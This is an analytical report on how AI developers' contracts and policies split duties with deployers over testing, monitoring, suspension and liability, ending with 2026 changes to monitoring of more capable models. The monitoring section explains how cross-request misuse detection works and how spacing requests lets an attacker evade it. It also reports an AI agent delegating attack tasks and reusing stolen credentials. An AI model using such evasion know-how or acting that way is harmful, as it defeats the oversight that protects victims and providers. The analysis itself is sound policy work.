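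Microsoft's published conditions for that service required the customer to switch on certain filters and instruct the model not to infringe copyright. The customer also had to test its product for output that reproduced other people's work and deal with any significant problem it found. The customer kept the test report, but had to give it to Microsoft when asking the company to cover a claim.

This is in effect an evaluation covenant, although a customer that skips the tests owes Microsoft nothing and only loses the protection. If a company has a 1% chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost it $3 million, the protection is worth about $30,000 a year, and the company should be willing to spend up to that much on meeting the conditions. Instead of inspecting thousands of products, Microsoft reads only the reports of the few customers that get sued, who have a strong incentive to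 provide them.

Under its service terms, OpenAI covers claims that an API customer's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This gives customers a reason to use the safeguards, but it doesn't require them to test whether the safeguards work.

These conditions appear where the developer has agreed to bear a loss. Once Microsoft pays for copyright claims, its customers have less reason to avoid them, so it asks for precautions it can check. For most other harms, the developer has made no such promise, and the testing clause stays vague. This suggests that a conflict of interest is the reason for precise duties. Uncertainty probably plays a part too, since nobody can predict which protected text a model will reproduce.

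The same design could work for safety. Anthropic could promise to cover the bank's losses from fraud carried out with the assistant, provided the bank had run specified misuse tests and fixed the problems they revealed. But Anthropic's standard terms cover the bank only against intellectual property claims. A broader promise would also cost the developer more. Copyright owners can recognise their own work, while a fraud victim may never learn that a model was involved.

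### What the deployer must watch for

Neither developer's contract contains a general duty to monitor users. Both make the customer responsible for what happens under its account, which gives the bank a reason to monitor them but lets it decide how. The bank could read a sample of conversations each week or wait for complaints. The contracts also don't set a period for keeping logs, whereas the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do.

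The flow-down clauses differ in wording. Under Anthropic's terms, the bank's users may use the service only if they follow Anthropic's rules. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer promises that it "will not permit" users to break OpenAI's rules. Under that wording, a bank that did not know about a user's phishing emails could argue that it had not permitted them.

Some duties to inform users are more specific. The bank must tell its customers that factual claims in the assistant's answers may be false and should be checked independently. Every consumer-facing chatbot built on Claude must disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface. An employer that gives its staff Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan must tell them that the employer can see their data and that Anthropic's usage policy applies. Under OpenAI's rules for synthetic voices,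 which are the most demanding, a customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must require its own users to follow the same rules.

The reporting duties are limited. Both companies require prompt notice if someone gains unauthorised access to the business's account. But Anthropic's standard terms do not require the bank to tell anyone if the assistant gives dangerous advice or the bank catches a customer using it for fraud. The usage policy includes a request to report harmful outputs ("please notify us") and an email address. Anthropic has a right to ask the bank for information, but this is little help until Anthropic suspects a problem.

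That is odd, because developers have their own legal duties to report serious incidents, and the deployer will often be the first to know of one. A developer worried mainly about what its new model might do would want incident reports from every customer, including the ones it trusts, and asking for them would take almost no effort. Developers probably designed the terms mainly with customer misuse in mind and were less concerned about unexpected model behavior. A developer may also prefer not to receive thousands of reports that it would then have to assess.

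### Suspension, notice and the chance to fix a problem

Anthropic has wide grounds for suspending a customer, including a reasonable belief that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, a risk to the service, a legal prohibition, and the loss of a supplier that Anthropic depends on. It may also suspend a customer if serving it would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". A seller that writes its own contract would have good reason to include this last ground, but it has nothing to do with safety, and neither uncertainty about the model nor carelessness by the deployer explains it.

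OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, as written, gives it a narrower right to suspend. OpenAI may suspend a customer if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, if the law requires it, or if suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The clause on violations does not mention reasonable belief, so a customer could argue that it permits suspension only for an actual violation, not a reasonably suspected one. OpenAI regains much of this discretion through its usage policies, which let it withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else".

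If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI may also ask the customer to suspend that user's account, rather than suspending the whole customer. If the customer doesn't act promptly, OpenAI may suspend the account itself. This works well for a company whose employees have ChatGPT accounts, but poorly for the bank's website, where a visitor using the chat window has no OpenAI account to suspend. The bank would have to block the visitor itself, and if it didn't, OpenAI's only remaining option would be to suspend the bank.

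The two companies make different promises about notice. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to notify a customer before suspending it, though it can skip this when necessary. It will also try to limit a suspension to what a security emergency requires, and to restore access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service "as soon as reasonably possible after" the cause is cured. This sentence is badly drafted and can be read to let both the notice and the resumption wait until the problem is over. Anthropic accepts no liability for the bank's losses in the meantime.

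A bank that commits a serious breach has 30 days to fix it before Anthropic can terminate the contract for that breach. This gives the bank limited protection, because Anthropic can suspend its access during those 30 days and can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. Anthropic could send both notices on the same day, so the bank could fix the breach within days and still lose the service a month later.

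OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has the same 30-day period but gives OpenAI no general right to terminate without a reason, so the chance to cure protects customers more there. OpenAI's older Business Terms gave customers more protection against suspension. They let OpenAI suspend for "repeated or material violations" of its policies and promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI suspend for any violation and promises only an attempt at notice.

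### Appeals, changed rules and withdrawn models

OpenAI's usage policies let customers contest a decision they think is mistaken, and OpenAI promises to "work to make things right". Anthropic's commercial terms have no appeal procedure, but a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, describes an Anthropic help page on warnings and appeals. According to the post, API customers get warnings when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds. The post doesn't give the thresholds and the commercial terms don't mention them, so a customer cannot calculate how close it is to a warning.

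If an appeal fails, both contracts require arbitration after a period of informal talks, 45 days for Anthropic and 60 for OpenAI. A bank whose assistant has been cut off can't wait that long. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order, but the bank would have to persuade the court that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, probably without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of changes to its terms, except for changes made in response to a new law, which can take effect immediately. OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice to do so. Customers have the same five days if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. OpenAI needs a customer's written agreement to materially reduce its promise to cover certain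 infringement claims, but no comparable term protects safety features.

Neither main contract guarantees that a particular model will remain available. If OpenAI retired the model behind the bank's assistant, the bank could argue that this reduced the service's functionality and end the contract, but it would still have to test a replacement. Anthropic's terms give the bank no special right to leave over a retired model, but they let it end the contract at any time.

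The developers' duties to act are narrower still. Under the enforcement clause in Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic "may" warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate, but doesn't have to. ConductAtlas reports that the November 2026 edition added warnings to that list, which gives Anthropic a gentler option but doesn't entitle anyone to a warning. The clearest commitment is that if Anthropic detects child sexual abuse material, it "will report" its findings to the authorities.

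Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to tell its customers when it discovers that a model behaves dangerously. If one bank's assistant started advising people in arrears to stop paying their rent, and Anthropic traced this to a recent model update, Anthropic's commercial terms would not oblige it to warn other banks using the same model. OpenAI reserves the right to share information about abusive content after it has cut off a customer, if reasonably necessary to protect others, but it has no duty to do so.

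### When the developer cannot switch the model off

If the bank downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, the developer would not see the traffic and could not suspend the bank's use. The developer could still set conditions on using the files through a licence.

Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, for example, has a use policy that forbids much the same things as Anthropic's, such as helping with fraud, violence or weapons. Licensees may not present the model's output as written by a human, and they must tell their own users about any known dangers of their system. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence, a requirement that acts as a flow-down clause. Meta may end the licence if a licensee breaks it, and the licensee must then delete the model.

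But the files keep working after the licence ends, so Meta would have to find out about the breach, identify the user and go to court. The user could contest a copyright claim, since lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters, but Meta could also sue for breach of contract. A fraudster who downloaded the model anonymously has little reason to fear enforcement, so the licence mostly constrains the companies that were least likely to misuse the model, such as a bank with a legal department.

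Other conditions in the Llama licence are much easier to enforce. Products have to display "Built with Llama", and a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission. These conditions protect Meta's brand and its position against large rivals. Meta can check whether a company meets them by looking at its website or annual report, whereas detecting violations of the ban on fraud would require access to conversations Meta will never see.

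Some OpenAI services include software that customers install on their own machines, and OpenAI's service terms require them to delete every copy when the contract ends. Like the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI can't see whether customers do this. But it licenses the software only for use with its online services, so cutting off those services removes most of the reason to keep a copy. An open-weight model's developer can't do the same, because the model runs without any connection to the developer.

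If the bank uses an open-weight model through a cloud company, that company has some of the control the developer gave up. For example, AWS's right to suspend Bedrock customers also covers models that are free to download elsewhere. The bank could get around a suspension by running the model on its own computers, so AWS has the most power over customers that lack the equipment or skill to do this.

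The table compares the main duties. The OpenAI column combines the May 2025 agreement with later policies and service terms.

| Duty or power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer promises a safety-test result | No | No, but the service must match its documentation | No |
| Deployer tests its product | Must evaluate outputs, by no set method | Must evaluate outputs, by no set method | User decides whether the model is suitable, at its own risk |
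| Human review of high-stakes decisions | Qualified person, in eleven areas | Required in sensitive areas | No general requirement |
| Disclosure of AI | Chatbots and high-risk recommendations | Generated speech, among others | No passing off output as human |
| Deployer reports misuse or harmful output | Requested | No general duty | Requested |
| Developer stops the use | May suspend on reasonable belief | May suspend for violations, legal reasons or emergencies | Can end the licence but not the use |
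| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, perhaps only afterwards | Reasonable efforts to notify first | None promised |
| Developer must intervene | No general duty | No general duty | No |

### Do the terms follow the model or the use?

Most of the deployer's duties depend on how it uses the model. A company that uses Claude to rank job applicants needs a qualified reviewer, whether it picks a version released last week or one that thousands of businesses have used for a year. If these duties existed because both sides were uncertain about the model, they should relax as experience accumulates, but the policy doesn't provide for that.

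A conflict of interest better explains the exceptions for favourable decisions. An insurer has good reason to check the claims Claude approves, because it loses money on wrong approvals, but less reason to check refusals, because the customer bears the loss when those are wrong. Anthropic requires review only of the refusals. A simpler explanation is also possible, because Anthropic describes the requirements as a way to protect individuals, and someone whose claim succeeds needs no protection. Under both explanations, the deployer's duty covers decisions that could harm someone else.

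Capability affects other terms. For example, Anthropic has the right to review traffic for Covered Models, though the contract sets no threshold for designating one. Anthropic also offers verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where the same knowledge can help an attacker or a defender. A security company can apply to the Cyber Verification Program and, if Anthropic accepts it, use Claude with adjusted safeguards.

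The verification programmes look like a response to private information. Anthropic knows enough about Claude's cybersecurity capabilities to block them by default, but it doesn't know whether someone asking for help with a software vulnerability is defending a network or attacking one. The applicant can supply that information, and Anthropic loosens the restriction in return, much as lenders give up their vetoes in Gârleanu and Zwiebel's model.

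So the public terms suggest that requirements for testing, human review and disclosure depend on the type of use, while access and the developer's own monitoring depend on capability. The evidence on capability is less complete, because Anthropic shows customers any additional terms for its verification programmes before granting access and does not include them in its public terms. Customers with access to the most dangerous capabilities may therefore have accepted much stricter duties to test and report than the bank has.

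## Surveys of standard terms, liability caps and indemnities

Three contracts are too few to show what is normal across the industry. Several research groups have collected standard terms from many AI companies and recorded which clauses each set contains. They looked mostly at copyright, disputes and who pays when something goes wrong, and much less at who tests a model or monitors its use.

### Whose terms the surveys cover

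Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the largest sample, 86 AI tools. The two law professors combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each set by hand, recording which of the listed clauses it contained. The professors settled any disagreements.

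The sample mixes developers such as OpenAI with deployers such as Jasper, which sells a writing tool that runs on other companies' models. It does not include contracts like the bank's. Newman and Sawicki dropped four business products, including IBM's Watson, because their sellers rely heavily on private documents. They also dropped five cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their percentages mostly describe terms that individuals and small businesses accept by clicking a button.

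Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read fewer contracts more closely. They took the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on November 6, 2025, and had two people separately answer 59 questions about each service. In 57 cases only one of the two reported something, and in 29 they gave different answers. Copilot accounted for 24 of these cases and Le Chat for two. An adjudicator then resolved the differences. If careful readers differ this often about what a contract contains, a gap of a few percentage points between two surveys doesn't mean much.

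*Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) is the survey closest to the bank's situation. It compares 20 standard contracts for customers in the UK and Europe from 13 providers, including Alibaba and Mistral as well as the large American companies. It covers both commercial and consumer terms, including those on acceptable use, liability for breach of contract and termination. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk recommends the survey in *Understanding AI provider terms before deployment* and warns that consumer and business terms "can vary dramatically". A bank employee who does office work through a personal account may therefore lose protections that the bank has paid for.

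### Users promise more than providers

*Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the terms of 13 providers in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. It found that the terms put the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content on the user without conditions. It compared this with the way online platforms present themselves as neutral carriers of other people's posts. AI providers have a weaker claim to neutrality than those platforms, because their own models write the answers.

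Little has changed for individuals. Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 tools they studied require the user to indemnify the provider, and 60 of those clauses can apply to any use of the service, even if the user has followed the rules. Only the providers of two tools, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promise to cover users if an output infringes someone's copyright. The terms of all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied make users responsible for outputs as well as inputs.

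Business customers have received more protection. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to cover copyright claims, but only for customers using its enterprise products or its API, the interface that connects other software to its models. The law firm Bristows reviewed ten sets of AI terms in *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025) and found that five included a copyright commitment for outputs. It lists common exceptions, including for customers who don't use the provider's filters or who ignore its instructions.

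Only businesses get an indemnity, although individuals often use the same models and nobody knows how courts will treat the outputs of either group. Uncertainty about the model therefore can't easily explain the difference. Bargaining power is a better explanation, since a large customer has lawyers who read the contract and can take its business to a rival.

Most providers also limit what a user can recover from them. Of the 86 tools, 72 cap damages. The most common formula, in 41 tools, sets the cap by reference to both a fixed sum and what the user has paid. Adobe Firefly's cap, for example, is the greater of $100 and three months' payments. Another 24 limit damages to what the user paid, and seven use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500. (Newman and Sawicki call all of these "liquidated damages" clauses, a label lawyers usually keep for a sum agreed in advance rather than a ceiling.)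 Most tools also have clauses that attack the claim itself:

- 83 exclude whole categories of damages, such as lost profits.
- 73 try to rule out claims for negligence.
- 58 cancel promises made outside the contract, which would make it hard to rely on a statement in a system card.

Newman and Sawicki estimate that a user bound only by the clauses found in most tools' terms would probably recover no more than $100, even after winning their case.

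Providers can usually change these terms alone. The contracts for 83 of the 86 tools let one side make changes without the other's agreement, and the contracts for 47 tools require no meaningful notice. The six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues give 30 days' notice of new terms, but their providers can change the services themselves without notice. Without changing the contract, a provider could replace a model that a customer had carefully tested.

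Arbitration clauses are less common in AI tools' terms than in other online contracts. Newman and Sawicki found them in the terms of 47 tools (54.7%) and bans on class actions in 44 (51.2%), compared with 66% and 65% in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries. One of Newman and Sawicki's footnotes gives 51% and 47%, but the counts in their tables support 54.7% and 51.2%. Arbitration matters for safety because it usually happens in private, so if a model harmed several customers in the same way, each might settle without learning about the others. The terms of 13 tools also require the parties to keep disputes confidential.

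### The TermScout percentages

Articles about AI contracts often quote figures from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. The figures appear in Mack's guide *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which compares AI vendors with sellers of other online software.

| Clause | AI vendors | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
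| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Covers the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" and does not give their number, dates or selection method. She thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of IT agreements, but most of those could be ordinary software contracts. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) repeated some of the figures in April 2025, so they are at least that old.

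The AI column may be based on 24 contracts. That is the smallest sample that fits every percentage in the column, assuming they all come from the same set of contracts. For example, 21 of 24 is 88% and 4 of 24 is 17%. This is only a guess, because some larger samples fit too, and any sample of 100 or more can produce any whole percentage.

If the guess is right, the margin of error on the 88% is about 13 percentage points, even for a random sample. The difference between 88% and 81% could easily be due to chance, but chance would be a much less likely explanation for the difference between 17% and 42% for documentation.

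The claim attached to the 88% figure has also changed as people repeated it. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* states that 88% of AI vendors cap liability at one month's subscription fee, and credits the law firm Jones Walker. Another page on the same site puts the typical cap for the same 88% at 12 months' fees, and a third gives the cap as "monthly or annual subscription fees". Mack's guide reports that 88% of vendors have a cap but doesn't give its level.

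A cap of 12 months' fees is the more believable figure. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) reports that 97% of vendors' standard contracts limited liability, and about half of those set the limit at 12 months' fees. That 97% is well above the 81% in Mack's guide, so the two samples or definitions must differ. TermScout's own *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* describes 12 months as the norm for online software. Bristows found that level in three of the ten sets of AI terms it reviewed, and a cap of €10,000 in another.

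Caps were normal long before generative AI, so a cap in an AI contract isn't evidence that the seller fears what its model might do. The shortage of documentation promises more likely reflects uncertainty, which vendors responded to by promising less themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with beta services. Mack reports that vendors defend the shortage by pointing out that AI output is probabilistic, which makes firm warranties hard to enforce.

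### A loss of $20 million

Suppose the bank pays its developer $600,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees. Fraudsters then use the bank's assistant to steal $20 million from people who have no contract with either company. The developer had promised in its documentation a filter that should have stopped the theft, but the filter failed.

If the victims sue the bank and win, the bank pays them $20 million. It can then claim against the developer over the broken filter, but the cap limits that claim to $600,000, or 3% of the loss. The bank might get nothing if the contract also excludes this category of damages.

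If the victims sue the developer instead, the cap doesn't limit their claim. The developer can then recover its losses from the bank if the bank's indemnity covers misuse by its users. How much it recovers depends on whether the bank's own liability has a cap and whether the bank can pay.

| Whom the victims sue | Contract and circumstances | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Developer's liability capped at $600,000 | $19.4 million | $0.6 million |
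| The developer | Deployer's indemnity has no cap | $20 million | Nothing |
| The developer | Deployer's indemnity capped at $600,000 | $0.6 million | $19.4 million |
| The developer | No cap, but the deployer has only $3 million | $3 million | $17 million |

The last three rows leave out the deployer's own claim over the failed filter, which could shift at most another $600,000.

A cap on the indemnity therefore moves $19.4 million of the cost from the bank to the developer. But according to TermScout, only 38% of AI vendors cap the customer's liability, and a contract can exempt the indemnity from a cap. The law firm Bennett Jones likewise warns in *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* that customers often have unlimited liability, while the vendor's cap is rarely more than the value of the contract.

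Negotiation can raise the vendor's cap, but often not by enough to cover much of a very large loss. In Legal Evolution's data, 39% of negotiated contracts capped liability at 12 months' fees, and roughly 30% at a larger defined amount. If the bank got the cap raised to three years' fees, it could recover $1.8 million, or 9% of its loss.

A developer might choose not to enforce an indemnity against a good customer. Newman and Sawicki point out, in the context of copyright, that this restraint may end if the developer goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy trustee has to collect money for the company's creditors and has no customers to keep happy. A bank that signs an unlimited indemnity because its supplier seems reasonable is therefore also relying on that supplier to stay solvent.

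### What caps do to the incentive to take care

A company shielded from a loss has less reason to prevent it. Suppose one more round of testing on the bank's assistant would cost $100,000 and cut the yearly chance of the $20 million loss from 2% to 1%. The test would prevent $200,000 of expected loss a year, so somebody should run it.

If the victims would sue the bank, the test saves the developer only 1% of $600,000, or $6,000, so the developer won't pay for it. The bank saves $194,000 and would pay for the test, but some tests need access that only the developer has, such as to a version of the model without its filters. The bank would then have to pay the developer to run the test, and would need a contract that let it check the work. A low cap therefore makes a precise evaluation duty more valuable to the deployer, but the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI don't include such a duty.

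The cap discourages testing less when a test protects many customers at once. If the same $100,000 test protected 100 businesses like the bank, it would save the developer $600,000, so the developer would run it. But the developer still wouldn't spend more than $600,000 on a test that prevents $20 million of expected losses across those customers. Caps should therefore discourage safety work on one customer's product the most, and work on the model itself somewhat less.

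An unlimited indemnity from a solvent bank further weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm, because the developer can recover even what it pays to outsiders. Its only remaining incentives are its reputation and its legal duties. This puts it in much the same position as the provider in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where only the deploying firms bear the cost of harm.

There is still a good case for liability caps between two companies. A 2% annual chance of losing $20 million costs $400,000 a year on average, two thirds of the bank's fee. A developer that bore all of that risk would have to charge around $1 million or turn the bank away. The bank also controls much of the risk, since it wrote the assistant's instructions and can block suspicious customers. Mack suggests liability should vary with how much control the vendor has, what the customer contributes, and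 exposure to regulation.

The case for making customers liable for outputs is much weaker when the customer is an individual. Pandit and colleagues object that consumers are held responsible for outputs even though they can't inspect the model, adjust its filters or see the hidden instructions that providers add to a prompt. Making people liable for something they can't control doesn't make them more careful. It might make them use the service less, but only if they have read the terms.

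None of these surveys tests whether providers with lower caps take less care. The effect on incentives is inferred from how much providers would have to pay, and reputation or regulation could offset much of it.

### The safety duties that few surveys code

Pandit and colleagues come closest to coding terms on monitoring and intervention. All six services use automated filtering or detection without explaining the methods, and all six allow the provider to suspend or terminate an account for violations. None specifies which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. Claude's terms also allow the provider to degrade the service, but don't explain what that involves.

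The findings on human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate are less clear. The detailed results in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the AI Accountability Lab's web page for the study, record that the terms of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all allow for a person to take part. A summary table on the same page, however, has a cross for each company under human moderation.

The study also found an unusual clause in Mistral's terms, which forbids the customer to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it. A deployer that reported an incident only because it thought a regulator ought to know would be in breach of contract. The clause discourages deployers from reporting dangerous behaviour, while the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do little to make them report it.

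Newman and Sawicki did not code duties to test a product, keep logs or report incidents. They mention earlier work by Henderson and Lemley, who studied how a few of the best-known AI companies restrict uses of their tools and argued that such terms won't succeed as private regulation of powerful models. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, scores a clause by comparing it with what other contracts do, but it concedes that AI clauses don't yet have settled benchmarks.

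None of these surveys relates the tightness of terms to a model's capability or to a conflict of interest. Doing so would be difficult with consumer terms if they vary as little as the ones Pandit and colleagues studied. Their six services run on quite different models, yet all six have the same answers on responsibility for outputs, filtering and suspension. Capability may have no effect on these clauses, or companies may be copying each other's terms, a trend that Pandit and colleagues mention, citing Edwards and colleagues.

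Terms sometimes differ between customers of the same service. Luma takes a broad copyright licence over what its free users upload, but may use, host and store paying users' material only to run the service and for similar purposes. Leonardo claims ownership of the images its free users create and lets paying users keep the rights to theirs. Uncertainty about the model can't explain either difference. Providers are evidently willing to write different standard terms for different customers when they have a commercial reason, though both examples concern copyright, not safety.

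## How monitoring terms changed with more capable models in 2026

It is easier to interpret a change in one company's terms than a difference between companies, because many of the company's customers and most of its contract stay the same. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep what they sent to its most capable models. Within three months, customers had objected, OpenAI had announced a rival arrangement, and Anthropic had promised to replace its own.

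### Record-keeping before June

Developers already kept records of what businesses did with their models. OpenAI logs prompts and answers on its API by default to detect abuse. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. A business can apply for zero data retention, which keeps its content out of the logs. If OpenAI approves, the business becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

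Under zero data retention, automated systems still monitor each request as it comes in and can refuse requests for malware. But they keep no copy, so they can't compare today's request with what the same customer asked for last week.

Customers on Amazon Bedrock were also protected because Anthropic did not see what they sent to its earlier models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, companies had approved Bedrock for internal use on that basis.

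### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic designated the new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and pose a higher risk if misused. Like Anthropic's contract, the page sets no threshold. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including cloud platforms.

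The important change was that customers could no longer opt out of data retention. A bank with zero data retention, for example, could keep that arrangement for older Claude models but not for Fable 5. The 30-day retention period did not exceed OpenAI's ordinary one.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attackers who spread their work over several sessions and accounts, and thieves who use a company's stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

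Checking related requests together can reveal attacks that are hard to detect one request at a time, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an automated check flags 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of the requests in a carefully disguised attack, blocking every flagged request would annoy honest customers and still let 90% of the attack through. If the system instead raises an alarm when at least seven of 100 related requests are flagged, it would catch about 88% of such attacks and raise a false alarm for about 0.4% of ordinary groups, assuming the requests are independent.

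An attacker can evade this system by spacing out requests. At one request a day, an attacker makes only 30 in any 30-day period, and the chance that at least seven look suspicious is under 3%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" time but never for 30 days specifically.

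The system in this example could work with only a running count of warnings instead of the full text. But if it raised an alarm, nobody could check whether the seven warnings came from one attack or seven unrelated misunderstandings. The case for keeping the full text therefore depends on how much checking an alarm needs.

### How AWS carried out the rule

AWS implemented the rule on Bedrock as an account setting. As of mid-June, customers could choose between several data retention modes. In "none", AWS stored nothing. In "default", AWS might keep data for safety purposes but did not share it with the model's developer. In "provider_data_share", AWS could keep the data and share it with the developer.

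Each model accepted only certain modes, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only the last one. If the bank's account was set to "none", AWS blocked its requests to Fable 5 and returned an error. One of the bank's programmers could fix this by sending AWS a short command to change the mode. AWS treated that command as the bank's instruction to share data with Anthropic, so it could have the same effect as a contract amendment.

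AWS would not pass on what the bank sent to Claude Opus 4.8, which supported the new sharing mode but didn't require it. A company could also stop its own staff from changing the mode. But Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, complained that AWS launched the setting at the same minute as the models, without warning security teams, and put the instructions for blocking it in an unannounced part of the documentation.

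AWS later began storing and reviewing the text instead of passing it to Anthropic. This addressed one of the objections to the June arrangement, but people outside the bank could still read its customers' conversations.

The first version lasted only three days, because on June 12 Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US government export control directive. Older models stayed available, and Anthropic's November list again shows Fable 5 as generally available. The withdrawal applied to all customers however carefully they used the models, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic judges them. But a developer can evidently stop the use of a model on another company's cloud within days, even for reasons unrelated to any customer's conduct.

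### Why customers objected

Most reported objections concerned who would hold the data. Farris argued that Bedrock had been valuable as neutral ground between companies and developers. Because Anthropic received the text, a company in a regulated industry had to list Anthropic as another business that handled its data, amend contracts and reconsider the legal basis for each use. A healthcare company might have an agreement with AWS that covered patient data but none with Anthropic. European companies also worried that US authorities could demand the stored conversations.

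*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use because of the requirement. According to The Information, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, some large customers had restricted which models their employees could use, and for which tasks, because they feared that developers would train on their data. Anthropic denied that training was the purpose of the requirement, and said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

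Anthropic had predicted in a report that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On August 19, it announced a way to look across many requests while continuing to offer zero data retention. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, Private Safety Processing works like this:

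1. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse, or for an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
3. If the systems find something, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI learns only the category of the problem and its severity.
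4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the customer. Its staff cannot read the text, even after an alert.
5. The customer can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show some of them to OpenAI.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, keeping them for human review because US law requires it to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers, not personal ChatGPT accounts.

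This design promises that OpenAI's staff cannot see the customer's text, but the customer must still let OpenAI's software scan it for attacks.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Customers that use it must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but they keep them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the stored text for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

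If the bank uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS runs the scans with Anthropic's software, and the data stays within AWS. When a scan finds a possible threat, the system creates a record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the record contains the category of harm, the status of the case, and the ID numbers of the suspicious conversations. The bank's security staff look up those conversations, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

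The table compares the three arrangements for a business that deals directly with the developer.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the text | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | The customer, for 30 days | The customer |
| Controls the encryption keys | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
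| Runs the detection | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reviews flagged text | Anthropic's staff may | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | The full text | Details such as the category of harm | Category and severity |
| Can cut off the customer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

As the last row shows, both companies kept the power to suspend a customer throughout, but under the newer arrangements each has much less evidence to base a suspension on. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic needs a reasonable belief before it suspends the bank, and it would have to base that belief on a category label and whatever the bank reports.

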